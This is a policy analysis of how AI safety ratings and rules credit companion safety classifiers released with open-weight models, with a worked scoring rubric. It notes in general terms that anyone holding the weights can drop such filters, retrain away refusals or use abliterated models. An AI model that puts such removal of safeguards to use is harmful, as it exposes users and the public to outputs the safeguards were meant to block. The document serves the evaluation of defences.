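When the deployer means well, a separate classifier can outlast the safeguards built into the model. Suppose the homework company installs Llama Guard 4 and later trains its main model on maths problems. The training changes the main model's weights but not the classifier's, so the classifier will still classify the same text the same way, even if the main model has become less likely to refuse.

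Suppose students send 1,000 harmful requests a year, and the original model answers 50 of them while the customised model answers 300. These figures are invented, but Meta's published recall for harmful answers in English is 69 per cent.

| | Harmful answers produced | Caught by the classifier | Seen by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | about 34 | about 16 |
| Customised model | 300 | 207 | 93 |

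The classifier prevents about six times as many harmful answers after the customisation as before, but it does not make up for the whole loss. Students see 93 harmful answers from the customised model with the classifier, compared with the 50 they would have seen from the original model without it.

Researchers have measured what customisation does to refusals and, separately, how accurate classifiers are. They do not appear to have published a test in which they customised a model, ran an unchanged classifier around it, and counted the harmful answers that got through. The experiment would be fairly cheap, since the models, datasets and classifiers are all free to download.

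The result might be worse than calculated. If customisation changes the model's style, the classifier's recall could fall. A check on prompts should be less sensitive to this, because the students write them. The company might also retrain the classifier on its own data, which could weaken it in the same way as the main model.

Data filtering should also survive this sort of accident, since training on maths problems won't teach a model virology. But if the company later connects its homework helper to a web search, the model may pick up hazardous material from the pages it reads. An output classifier would still check the answer before the student saw it.

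## How existing ratings and rules treat the tools

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. None of the indicators is about safety tools that a developer publishes for deployers, such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, so a reviewer who wants to credit these tools has to do so under an indicator written for something else.

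### How much a tool could move a grade

The institute's staff gather evidence on each indicator and record it in grading sheets. Reviewers then give each company one letter grade per domain, without scoring individual indicators. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer can treat an indicator as decisive while another ignores it. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

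If one of five reviewers raises a company's grade in a domain from C (2.0) to C+ (2.3) because the company published a classifier, its domain score rises by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01. If all five do so, the overall score rises by 0.05. That would not have closed OpenAI's 0.27 lead over Google DeepMind, but it could have erased Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud.

Outsiders cannot tell whether any reviewer did this, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only a digest of the comments. Reviewers could also reach opposite conclusions from the same grading scale. In the Current Harms domain, an A requires "strong resilience to adversarial attacks", which a filter does not provide if an attacker can leave it out. A C requires "reasonable robustness" and that serious harms are "mostly controlled", and a reviewer thinking of ordinary users might count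 a popular filter towards the second requirement.

### The indicator on fine-tuning

The closest indicator is "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", one of nine in Current Harms. On its grading sheet, the Future of Life Institute defines it as whether companies prevent the removal of "built-in safety measures" during fine-tuning. The Institute says the core safety filters stay active when customers fine-tune a model on the company's own platform, but when a company releases full weights, users can potentially disable every protection "unless tamper-resistant controls are in place".

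A companion classifier doesn't fit this definition, because it isn't built in and doesn't stop anyone from retraining the main model. But the institute's shorter summary of the same indicator refers to protections that keep fine-tuning from disabling "important safety mechanisms or filters". On a literal reading of that wording, a companion classifier would easily pass, since retraining the main model doesn't change the classifier.

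The sheet lists open-weight releases by eight of the nine companies. Anthropic, the ninth, has none.

| Company | Open weights listed | Tamper-resistant safeguards | Companion classifier named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Not addressed | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma | Not addressed | None |
| Meta | Llama, up to Llama 4 | Recorded as absent | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series | Recorded as absent | None |
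| xAI | Grok 1 | Recorded as absent | None |
| DeepSeek | Its frontier models | Recorded as absent | None |
| Z.ai | Its frontier model | Recorded as absent | None |
| Mistral AI | Its frontier models | Recorded as absent | None |

OpenAI is the only company whose entry names a companion tool. Meta had published Llama Guard by then, Google ShieldGemma and Alibaba Qwen3Guard, but this sheet mentions none of these guard models.

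It isn't clear that the mention helps OpenAI either. The entry groups gpt-oss-safeguard with gpt-oss as released open weights, and adds only that the tool supports custom safety policies. A reviewer could read this as evidence of a safeguard or as a second set of weights for people to modify. OpenAI and Google may have gained more from the third column, since the sheet records the lack of tamper-resistant safeguards for six companies but omits it for these two. Casper and colleagues had found no report of tamper-resistant training from either company.

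The indicator does count filters when a company enforces them. For Anthropic and Google, the sheet records that safety mitigations are in place when customers fine-tune certain models through a hosted service. Open-weight developers object to this difference in treatment.

Releasing weights counts in a developer's favour under "User Privacy", another indicator in the domain, because the institute treats downloadable weights as evidence that people can run powerful models privately. The same release can therefore hurt a developer on one indicator and help it on another, and each reviewer decides which matters more.

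### Mostly closed flagships

The grading sheets centre on each company's flagship model. For OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, the four companies with established guard models, the flagships were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark and a Qwen Max model. All four were closed, so the companies' published classifiers have little bearing on how safe those models are.

Of the nine companies rated, only DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral AI had open-weight flagship models. Mistral AI released Shieldstral two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its overall score of 0.33, the lowest of the nine, does not show how reviewers would have judged a companion tool. Meta's Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open were also released too late to be considered.

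The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". The suggestions include writing a fuller safety framework, setting measurable thresholds and protecting whistleblowers, but not publishing a safety classifier or making weights harder to tamper with. So this edition gives developers little reason to release a classifier that takes little work to build just to raise their grade, which was one of the worries about crediting the tools. It gives them equally little reason to do the harder work on the weights.

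### Tests with and without filters

A rating can also credit a filter by accident, if it uses test results from a system that had one switched on. Current Harms includes four sets of safety benchmarks, and their grading sheets give the model tested and the date of the results, but not whether a classifier was running.

Testing models with a safety classifier could change the order of the companies. HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford University, includes HarmBench, which tests resistance to jailbreaks. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.47 out of 1 on HarmBench, DeepSeek's model 0.68 and Z.ai's 0.80. If testers had run Mistral's model with Llama Guard 4, the classifier might have caught 69 per cent of the unsafe answers, its published recall in English. Assuming the score is the share of safe answers, the unsafe share would then fall from 0.53 to about 0.16, and Mistral's score would rise to about 0.84,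 ahead of both competitors. Its score might fall on XSTest, which checks the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, because Llama Guard 4 also flags some harmless answers.

The institute advises Mistral AI to improve its weak benchmark performance. The company could do that by training its model differently or, if testers allowed it, by attaching Shieldstral. Only the change in training would help someone who downloads the weights without Shieldstral.

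Comparisons between open and closed models may already be uneven. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tests models on hazardous virology questions, with lower scores being better. DeepSeek's and Mistral's models both scored 100, the worst possible score, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. Anthropic has classifiers for harmful biological questions and pays outsiders up to $35,000 for a new way around them. Part of the gap came from those classifiers if they were running during the test, but if they were off, it came from the models' own training. A reviewer who wants to compare the models without added filters needs scores measured with the classifiers off, and has no way to tell whether these were.

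In the Risk Assessment domain, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute records whether filters were on. For outside testing before release, the sheet lists the highest level of access each company allowed. OpenAI and Meta gave testers a version with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests, and Google DeepMind switched off its filters in the area under test. The institute records this as evidence of how thorough the testing was, since a filter could hide what a model can do. These tests are meant to exclude the effect of a companion classifier. OpenAI separately gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prototypes of its safeguards, which is a way of testing the filter itself.

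No results were available for Meta's Muse Spark on any of the four benchmark sets, so reviewers graded Meta on harms without any of the index's standard measurements of harmful output.

### Credit for classifiers that a company runs itself

In their published comments, reviewers mention classifiers mainly as something a company operates. In the Existential Safety domain, they described Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the company's own system of filters, as one of several constructive attempts, but judged those attempts "entirely inadequate" overall.

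Z.ai told the institute that its Safety Center, a team with more than ten technical staff, works on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and online safety controls. Reviewers raised Z.ai's Safety Frameworks grade slightly for having a dedicated safety team, not for any particular classifier. But the grade shows how a company can get indirect credit for filtering its own service even though the filter isn't released with the weights.

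A companion tool might also count as research. One indicator, "Technical AI Safety Research", tracks publications relevant to extreme risks. Its examples are interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), scalable oversight and tests of dangerous capabilities. Whether a paper on a guard model qualifies could depend on the reviewer. The developer would get this credit for adding to public knowledge, regardless of how many people ran the classifier.

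### SaferAI's indicators

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' published safety frameworks, devised the four indicators that the Future of Life Institute uses for its Safety Frameworks domain. They cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The institute's own panel does the scoring, so its grades cannot show how SaferAI would score a tool released with an open-weight model.

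The institute's definitions of the four indicators don't mention tools that a developer supplies to others. The closest is "Risk Treatment", which covers control of access to the model, measures at deployment against misuse and accidental harm, and evidence that the result is safe. A companion classifier could count as a deployment measure, particularly against accidents.

But under the definitions, companies should also show that a measure works. The definitions describe two indicators, one that signals when a risk is approaching a critical level and one that shows how effective the safeguards are. When the first crosses a set value, the second must also reach a set value. The company is supposed to monitor both from training through deployment.

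A hosted classifier can meet a requirement like this. If the rule requires it to block 90 per cent of dangerous answers, the company can test it, find that it blocks 95 per cent, and keep checking. If the same classifier is an optional download that half of deployers run, and dangerous answers are spread evenly among deployers, it blocks at most 47.5 per cent of them. If the dangerous answers all come from deployers who leave it out, it blocks none. The developer can't find out which case is closer to the truth. A reviewer who applied the definition strictly would have to reject the classifier for lack of evidence, even if it had prevented much harm.

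Four of the nine companies had no published framework: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral AI. These four include every company with an open-weight flagship. They had no document in which to list a classifier as a mitigation, and their grades in the domain were D− or F.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), produced with researchers from MIT and Princeton, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models and practices. The average score was 41.

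A disclosure index can reward a company for publishing a fact, whether or not the fact is favourable. Meta, for example, deserves credit for disclosing that Llama Guard 4 has low recall outside English, but it would deserve the same credit if the recall were high. A high transparency score is therefore not evidence that a company's tools work or that anyone uses them.

Stanford CRFM's summary of the results doesn't mention safety classifiers, so it doesn't show whether the index credits them. The scores do suggest that publishing a guard model has little influence on a company's total. IBM and Alibaba both publish guard models, but IBM scored 95 and Alibaba scored 26. Meta's score fell by 29 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, although it released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025. CRFM made several indicators harder between those editions, which probably explains part of the fall.

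The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight closed developers, overall and in every domain. That is nearly the reverse of the Future of Life Institute's results, where the three companies with open-weight flagships received two Fs and a D−. The two indexes cover different companies and measure different things, so whether either one supports a claim that open-weight developers are responsible or irresponsible depends on what it measures. Neither result provides much evidence about companion tools.

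The transparency index covers disclosures about usage and about a product's effects after release. Raters lack this kind of information for companion tools.

### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute summarises its main provisions for reviewers as background, not as a scoring guide.

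According to the institute's summary of Measure 5.1, signatories will implement safety mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model ...", so that systemic risks are acceptable. The summary doesn't specify how well a mitigation must withstand an attacker, or whether that requirement depends on how the company releases the model. It also doesn't mention companion tools.

Other measures in the summary are relevant to a filter that deployers can remove. Measure 4.1 requires clear thresholds for acceptable risk, with safety margins for uncertainty and "potential mitigation failure". Under Measure 4.2, a company decides whether to release a model based on whether the risks are acceptable. It must also document and justify its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

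Suppose the developer of the earlier model, which scores 8 for harm when bare and 3 with a classifier, has set the limit at 5. If the developer hosts the model, it can enforce the filter, count the risk as 3 and release the model with a margin of 2. If it publishes the weights, it can predict with near certainty that some deployers will leave the classifier out, and no sensible margin would cover that mitigation failure. Even if most deployers use the filter, a single one without it may be enough for a catastrophe. On this reading, a removable filter can add to a case for release, but the developer can't rely on it to bring the risk below the limit. The developer would need safeguards that stay in the weights, or a model whose bare score is already under 5.

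This is an inference from how the measures fit together, and the AI Office could take a different view. Meta's own framework is more direct, and the institute's sheet quotes it as requiring mitigations to be robust against attacks that are "realistic given the deployment strategy and threat scenario". Since Meta assumes that attackers can retrain open weights, a classifier could count as a mitigation for Meta AI but not for a Llama download.

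The Code also covers only some of the risks that companion tools address. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but a homework helper describing a dangerous dare to a twelve-year-old is unlikely to count as one. The case for companion classifiers is strongest for everyday harms like this, which mostly fall outside this part of the Code, so a classifier that earns no credit here may still be useful.

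### Other laws and commitments

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 address similar risks mainly by requiring disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they apply mitigations against catastrophic risks and how they review whether those mitigations are adequate when deciding to deploy a model. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

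The provisions the institute cites don't name companion tools or set a standard for filters. A developer could presumably list its classifier as a mitigation if it described how it had judged the classifier adequate. That description would be useful to raters because the developer would have to say whether it assumed deployers would run the tool.

Mistral AI and the other signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, agree to keep severe risks below thresholds they set themselves. They may take "implemented safeguards" and the deployment context into account. The wording leaves unclear whether a developer implements a safeguard by supplying a classifier for deployers to run.

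DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed a set of commitments that covers open release, published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The signatories undertake to "adopt appropriate security and safety measures for open-source initiatives" and to manage risks throughout development and deployment. Publishing a guard model such as Qwen3Guard could plausibly count as an appropriate measure, but so could filtering the training data or taking a much smaller step. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed commitments of this sort as "generic". Because the text doesn't define "appropriate", a rater can't use it to decide how much credit a signatory's classifier should get.

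## How a rubric could weigh the tools against built-in safeguards

Existing ratings and rules leave the question open, but some specialists take the middle position that credit for a companion tool should depend on whose misuse or mistake the rater is worried about. Tse and colleagues put this most clearly in the 2026 framework from Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They write that anyone with the weights can "trivially disable or bypass" a guard model, but they still expect guard models to help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give deployers a starting point for their own safety systems.

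Tse and colleagues also list releasing a safety classifier as an example of best practice, citing Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, but they do so in a passage about documentation. They write that the risk remaining after release "depends largely on whether that [safety] training will survive". A developer who followed this advice would publish a classifier but leave it out of the estimate of remaining risk.

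The same three benefits appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from August 2025. Tse and colleagues cite it for them, so the two documents are not independent support. The institute contrasts external safeguards with defences that people can't easily separate from the model. It names training data curation and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques, but describes its ratings as its researchers' best guesses. Neither document's passage on external safeguards reports a test of whether a published classifier deters anyone.

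An older version of the idea came out of a workshop in April 2024. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) separates reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions, from intentional misuse. It connects reckless use with product safety, such as preventing unintended harm to individual users, and says misuse may call for public safety measures such as biosecurity protocols. It lists Llama Guard under guidance and tools for deployers, separately from "durable model-level safeguards".

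A rater should examine the claim that classifiers deter unsophisticated actors before relying on it, because they do so mainly when someone else deploys the model. A teenager who asks a school's chatbot how to make a bomb faces whatever filter the school installed, but a teenager who runs the model at home faces no filter and can download an abliterated model that won't refuse the request.

That suggests separating cases by what the deployer wants. In ordinary deployment, the deployer wants a safe system even if some users do not, whereas in deliberate misuse the deployer wants to cause harm.

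### Three rules and two releases

A rubric can deal with companion tools in at least three ways. It can give them no credit, add points for them to a single total, or score ordinary deployment and deliberate misuse separately.

This example compares these rules using two equally capable models and invented figures. Both releases have the same refusal training. Release A also comes with a companion classifier. Release B has no classifier, but its developer removed hazardous material from the training data. The rubric gives five points for refusal training, two for filtering the data and, if it credits classifiers at all, two for a classifier.

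A scores 5 and B scores 7 if the rubric gives no credit for the classifier. If the rubric adds that credit into a single total, both score 7, even though the two developers did very different things and their models would fail for different users.

Separate scores require an estimate of how much harm each release prevents. Let *b* be the share of harm that the built-in safeguards stop, *u* the share of deployers who use the tool, and *c* the share of the remaining harm that the tool catches when a deployer uses it. Then

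harm prevented = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *u* × *c*)

For ordinary deployment, *b* is 0.5 for both releases, assuming that removing virology from the training data does little for the users of a homework helper. For A's classifier, *u* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.7. Out of 100 harmful answers, A's refusal training stops 50. Deployers who use the classifier handle 20 of the other 50, and it catches 14 of those. That leaves 36, so A prevents 0.64 of the harm, compared with 0.50 for B.

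For deliberate misuse, *u* is 0 because filters can't constrain someone who holds the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a paper on testing open-weight models without their safeguards, makes the same point. A has only its refusal training, which is easy to remove, so its *b* is 0.05. B's data filtering is harder for an attacker to undo, so its *b* is 0.40.

| Rule | Release A | Release B |
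|---|---|---|
| No credit for the tool | 5 | 7 |
| Points added to one total | 7 | 7 |
| Separate scores: ordinary deployment | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores: deliberate misuse | 0.05 | 0.40 |

A rater who wants a ranking can combine the two scores. If *w* is the weight on ordinary deployment, A comes first when

0.64*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*) > 0.50*w* + 0.40(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to 0.14*w* > 0.35(1 − *w*), or *w* above about 0.71. The rater has to put more than about 71 per cent of the weight on ordinary deployment before the release with the classifier ranks first.

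At equal weights, the classifier can at most bring A into a tie with the other release. Even if every deployer used it, A would prevent 0.85 of the harm in ordinary deployment.

The ranking comes from illustrative numbers, so it is not evidence that data filtering beats classifiers in general, but it does show what a rater has to estimate. In the single total, all of those estimates are hidden in the decision to give each practice two points.

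*PRISM* (2024), an earlier design proposal for the safety of open models, would weigh the safeguards the other way. It favours modular filters that check prompts and answers independently of the main model, and calls the reinforcement learning used to align models "brittle" by comparison. This view is reasonable for ordinary deployment, where a company may weaken its model's refusals by retraining it but leave the filter untouched. It is much harder to defend when the user never installs the filter.

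### Where the example may flatter A

In the formula, the classifier catches 70 per cent of the harmful requests that refusal training misses. A rater would probably take that figure from the classifier's published recall, measured on a broad mixture of harmful items. Using it here assumes independence, meaning that a harmful request that gets past the model is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier.

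A test might use 100 harmful requests, 50 of them blunt enough for the model to refuse and 50 disguised well enough that it complies. If the classifier flags 45 of the blunt requests and 25 of the disguised ones, its recall is 70 per cent. But the model would have refused the blunt requests anyway, so the classifier adds protection only on the disguised ones. It catches half of those, so *c* is 0.5 and A's score for ordinary deployment falls to 0.60.

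There is some reason to expect this overlap. Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are both built from their developers' own general models, and *TRACE* describes YuFeng-XGuard, a guard from Alibaba, as built on that company's Qwen3. A guard and a main model that started from the same weights may both miss the same disguised request. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a shared base model can produce "correlated and cascading failures". They are discussing many applications built on one model, but the concern also applies to a filter that shares the main model's base. A deployer can reduce the overlap by choosing a guard from a different family, although two companies may well have trained on similar public data. *PRISM*'s filters run separately from the main model, but they could still fail on the same requests.

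The example also assumes that harm is spread evenly among deployers. Companies that install a classifier are probably more careful than average, and their systems may have caused less harm even without it. If the 40 per cent who use the tool account for only a fifth of the harm, the effective value of *u* is 0.2 and A's score is 0.57. The same correction applies if half of the tool's users would otherwise have run another filter.

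### Where it may flatter B

B's score for deliberate misuse depends on what the attacker wants, because filtering does little against general tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues add that it has not produced durable safeguards for narrower scientific topics either. They leave open whether it can limit offensive hacking, which overlaps heavily with defensive security work. If filtering protects against only half of the deliberate harm and B is no better than A on the rest, B's score falls from 0.40 to 0.225.

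Customisation also changes the comparison. If harmless retraining lowers *b* from 0.5 to 0.3 for both releases in ordinary deployment, B prevents 30% of the harm and A prevents about 50%, because A's classifier still works.

| Change to the example | A, ordinary | B, ordinary | B, deliberate | Weight on ordinary deployment at which A overtakes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 71% |
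| The tool catches half of what refusal training misses | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 78% |
| The tool's users account for a fifth of the harm | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 83% |
| Both of the above | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 88% |
| Retraining weakens refusals in both models | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 64% |
| Filtering covers half of the deliberate harm | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 56% |

A's score for deliberate misuse is 0.05 in every row. The break-even weight ranges from 56 to 88 per cent under plausible changes, so a rater who set the cut-off at 71 per cent would be claiming far more precision than anyone has.

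### Choosing the weight

The weight represents how much harm the rater thinks each kind of deployment would cause with no safeguards, not how many users it has. In the original example, A prevents an extra 14 per cent of the ordinary harm and B an extra 35 per cent of the deliberate harm, so A is better overall if ordinary harm is more than two and a half times as large as deliberate harm. Setting the weight means comparing many bad answers to teenagers with a small chance of a disaster, and people who agree on every number in the table may still disagree about the weight.

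The relative weight of tools and built-in safeguards should depend on what the model can do. Tse and colleagues calibrate precautions in a similar way, asking for the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for releases well below that level. They also cite evidence from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

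A rubric could follow this pattern. For a small model that would stay acceptably safe even after malicious modification, the rater might give ordinary deployment 90 per cent of the weight, and A would score 0.58 to B's 0.49. For a model near the frontier, the rater might give ordinary deployment 30 per cent, and B would score 0.43 to A's 0.23. Both weights are judgements, but the rater can publish them and readers can substitute their own.

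A more cautious rater could publish the two scores without combining them. Someone choosing a model for a school would then look at one score, and a government worried about weapons would look at the other. But people want rankings. The Future of Life Institute converts its letter grades to numbers and averages them, and a journalist given two scores would probably do the same with equal weights, so the rater may as well choose the weights openly.

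### Attachment and evidence of use

Since nobody knows *u* for any of these tools, a rater needs a proxy for it. The degree of attachment is a reasonable start, because a filter that is on by default in the developer's own code should reach more deployers than one on a separate page. If attachment raises *u* from 0.1 to 0.4, A's score for ordinary deployment rises from about 0.54 to 0.64. Those values of *u* are guesses too. It seems fairly safe to assume that closer attachment means a higher *u*, but not to assume how much higher.

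A licence that requires the filter should probably earn only a little more credit than a recommendation to use it. Srikumar and colleagues point out that developers may have to rely on legal action or community pressure to enforce use restrictions, and that such terms may push people towards less restricted models. A company with lawyers would take the clause seriously, but someone running the model on a home computer has little reason to.

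Hosting platforms could do more than any licence. If the platforms that serve most of A's users ran the classifier by default and *u* reached 0.8, A would prevent 0.78 of the ordinary harm. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) recommends spreading responsibility for open models across the companies that train them, the companies that adapt them and others. A rating of developers shouldn't count the platform's decision as the developer's achievement, but it could give the developer some credit for making that decision easier, such as by supplying a tested configuration or persuading a platform to turn the classifier on.

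To go beyond attachment, a rubric could start every tool at a low assumed value of *u* and let the developer raise it with evidence. A list of platforms that run the tool by default or an independent survey of deployers would count, but download counts would not. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hosting services consider publishing aggregate figures on use and violations, since developers can't see what happens to downloaded copies. If those figures also included how much traffic went through a filter, raters would have their first real estimate of *u* for hosted models.

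This scheme favors large companies because they can pay for a survey and university groups can't. A rater could avoid this problem by running one survey covering every tool, which would also make the answers comparable.

### Accuracy, and equal demands on built-in safeguards

The tool's accuracy affects *c* directly, so a rater shouldn't give a weak classifier the same points as a strong one. A rubric should ask for recall by language and by hazard, not just a single average. With Meta's published recall for Llama Guard 4 as *c* and the other figures unchanged, A would prevent 0.64 of the ordinary harm in English and 0.59 across the seven other languages Meta tested. The rubric should also ask for the false positive rate, since users will drop a tool that blocks too many harmless answers, which lowers *u*.

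Ideally, someone other than the developer would run the tests, but that would be a demanding standard at present. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none. The review covers tests of models, not classifiers, but it suggests that few developers would pass if a rubric suddenly required strong evidence. A rater could give half the credit for a developer's own detailed results and the rest for an independent test.

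Built-in safeguards need the same scrutiny as released tools. If A's developer has to prove that its classifier works while B's developer gets full points for a sentence about "filtered data", the rubric favours B for reasons unrelated to safety. A rater should therefore ask how much training it takes to undo a built-in safeguard, at what cost, and for which hazards.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that would supply some of this. It includes the effort needed to bypass a model's safety, whether testing confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass it, and how much additional training degrades the safeguards. It also covers whether the developer checked for lost safety after changes such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The section on quantitative evidence is optional, which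 may be sensible for a form that many small developers have to fill in, but a rater awarding points for durability should require that evidence.

### Tools that work with any developer's model

B's deployers could also use A's classifier. If B's developer recommended it and 40 per cent of B's deployers adopted it, with the same catch rate, B would prevent 0.64 of the ordinary harm. B would then match A in ordinary deployment and remain well ahead on deliberate misuse.

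François and colleagues write that deployers often combine open and closed tools, and they name Mistral AI's hosted moderation service as one a company can use with an open model. Some guards also adapt more easily to a new setting than others. Only four of the guards in *TRACE*, including YuFeng-XGuard and NVIDIA's guard, can sort prompts into risk categories that the user defines.

A rubric can score the developer and the release separately. A company that publishes a useful classifier gets credit once, under a criterion for contributions to other people's safety work, regardless of which models the classifier ends up protecting. Each model release is scored with the classifier that its developer recommends and has tested with it, no matter who made the classifier. Meta would get developer credit for Llama Guard 4 but little release credit for a classifier with Muse Glimmer, because Meta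 asks deployers in the model card to add guardrails without naming any.

A drawback of this approach is that a developer could earn release-level credit by adding one sentence to its documentation that names a rival's free tool. Requiring published test results for the model and tool together would at least rule out credit for a tool that nobody had tested with the model. The results would also help deployers, who otherwise have to find out for themselves whether the tool recognises harm in that model's style of writing.

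### Counting each tool once

Lists of good practice are hard to use as scoring criteria because their categories overlap. Srikumar and colleagues describe fifteen strategies and mention filters three times: Llama Guard as an example of tooling for deployers, content filters as an example of durable model-level safeguards, and application-specific filters as an example of safety measures for a particular use. The framework by Tse and colleagues mentions classifiers both among the safeguards added during development and in its advice on documentation at release.

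The overlap does no harm in a list of advice, but in a rubric that gave two points for each heading, one classifier could earn six points, more than the five for refusal training in the example. It might earn still more if the rubric also counted the accompanying paper as safety research, or used benchmark results from a system with the classifier switched on.

To avoid double counting, the rater lists everything the developer released before scoring and assigns each item to one criterion. An item may count a second time only if it serves a separate purpose, as when a developer uses its classifier to clean the training data and also publishes it for deployers. Benchmark scores should come from the model without filters, with any results from a filtered system shown next to them.

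### Whether zero credit would discourage release

Supporters of credit could argue that if a rubric ignores companion tools, developers will stop publishing them. François and colleagues see concern about reputation as a motive for companies that build on AI models, and it could similarly motivate the companies that train the models.

There is limited evidence for this worry so far. Meta, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral AI all published classifiers while the *AI Safety Index* had no indicator for them, so they must have had other reasons. A published classifier can attract deployers to a company's models, and one the company already uses internally takes little work to release. But Meta released Muse Glimmer without a classifier under the same conditions, and nobody outside the company knows whether a few points would have changed that. Smaller developers have less to gain from publicity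 and may respond differently from large ones.

Giving the tools no credit might also affect their quality more than it affects how many are released. A company that has already published a classifier may see no reason to pay for better recall in Thai or Arabic if no rater checks it. Credit tied to accuracy and use would give the company a reason, but a flat two points for publishing any classifier would not.

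Scoring deliberate misuse and ordinary deployment separately removes much of the problem. The developer of Release A gets no credit for its classifier under deliberate misuse, but still gains 0.14 under ordinary deployment for publishing it. To improve its misuse score, the developer has to work on the weights.
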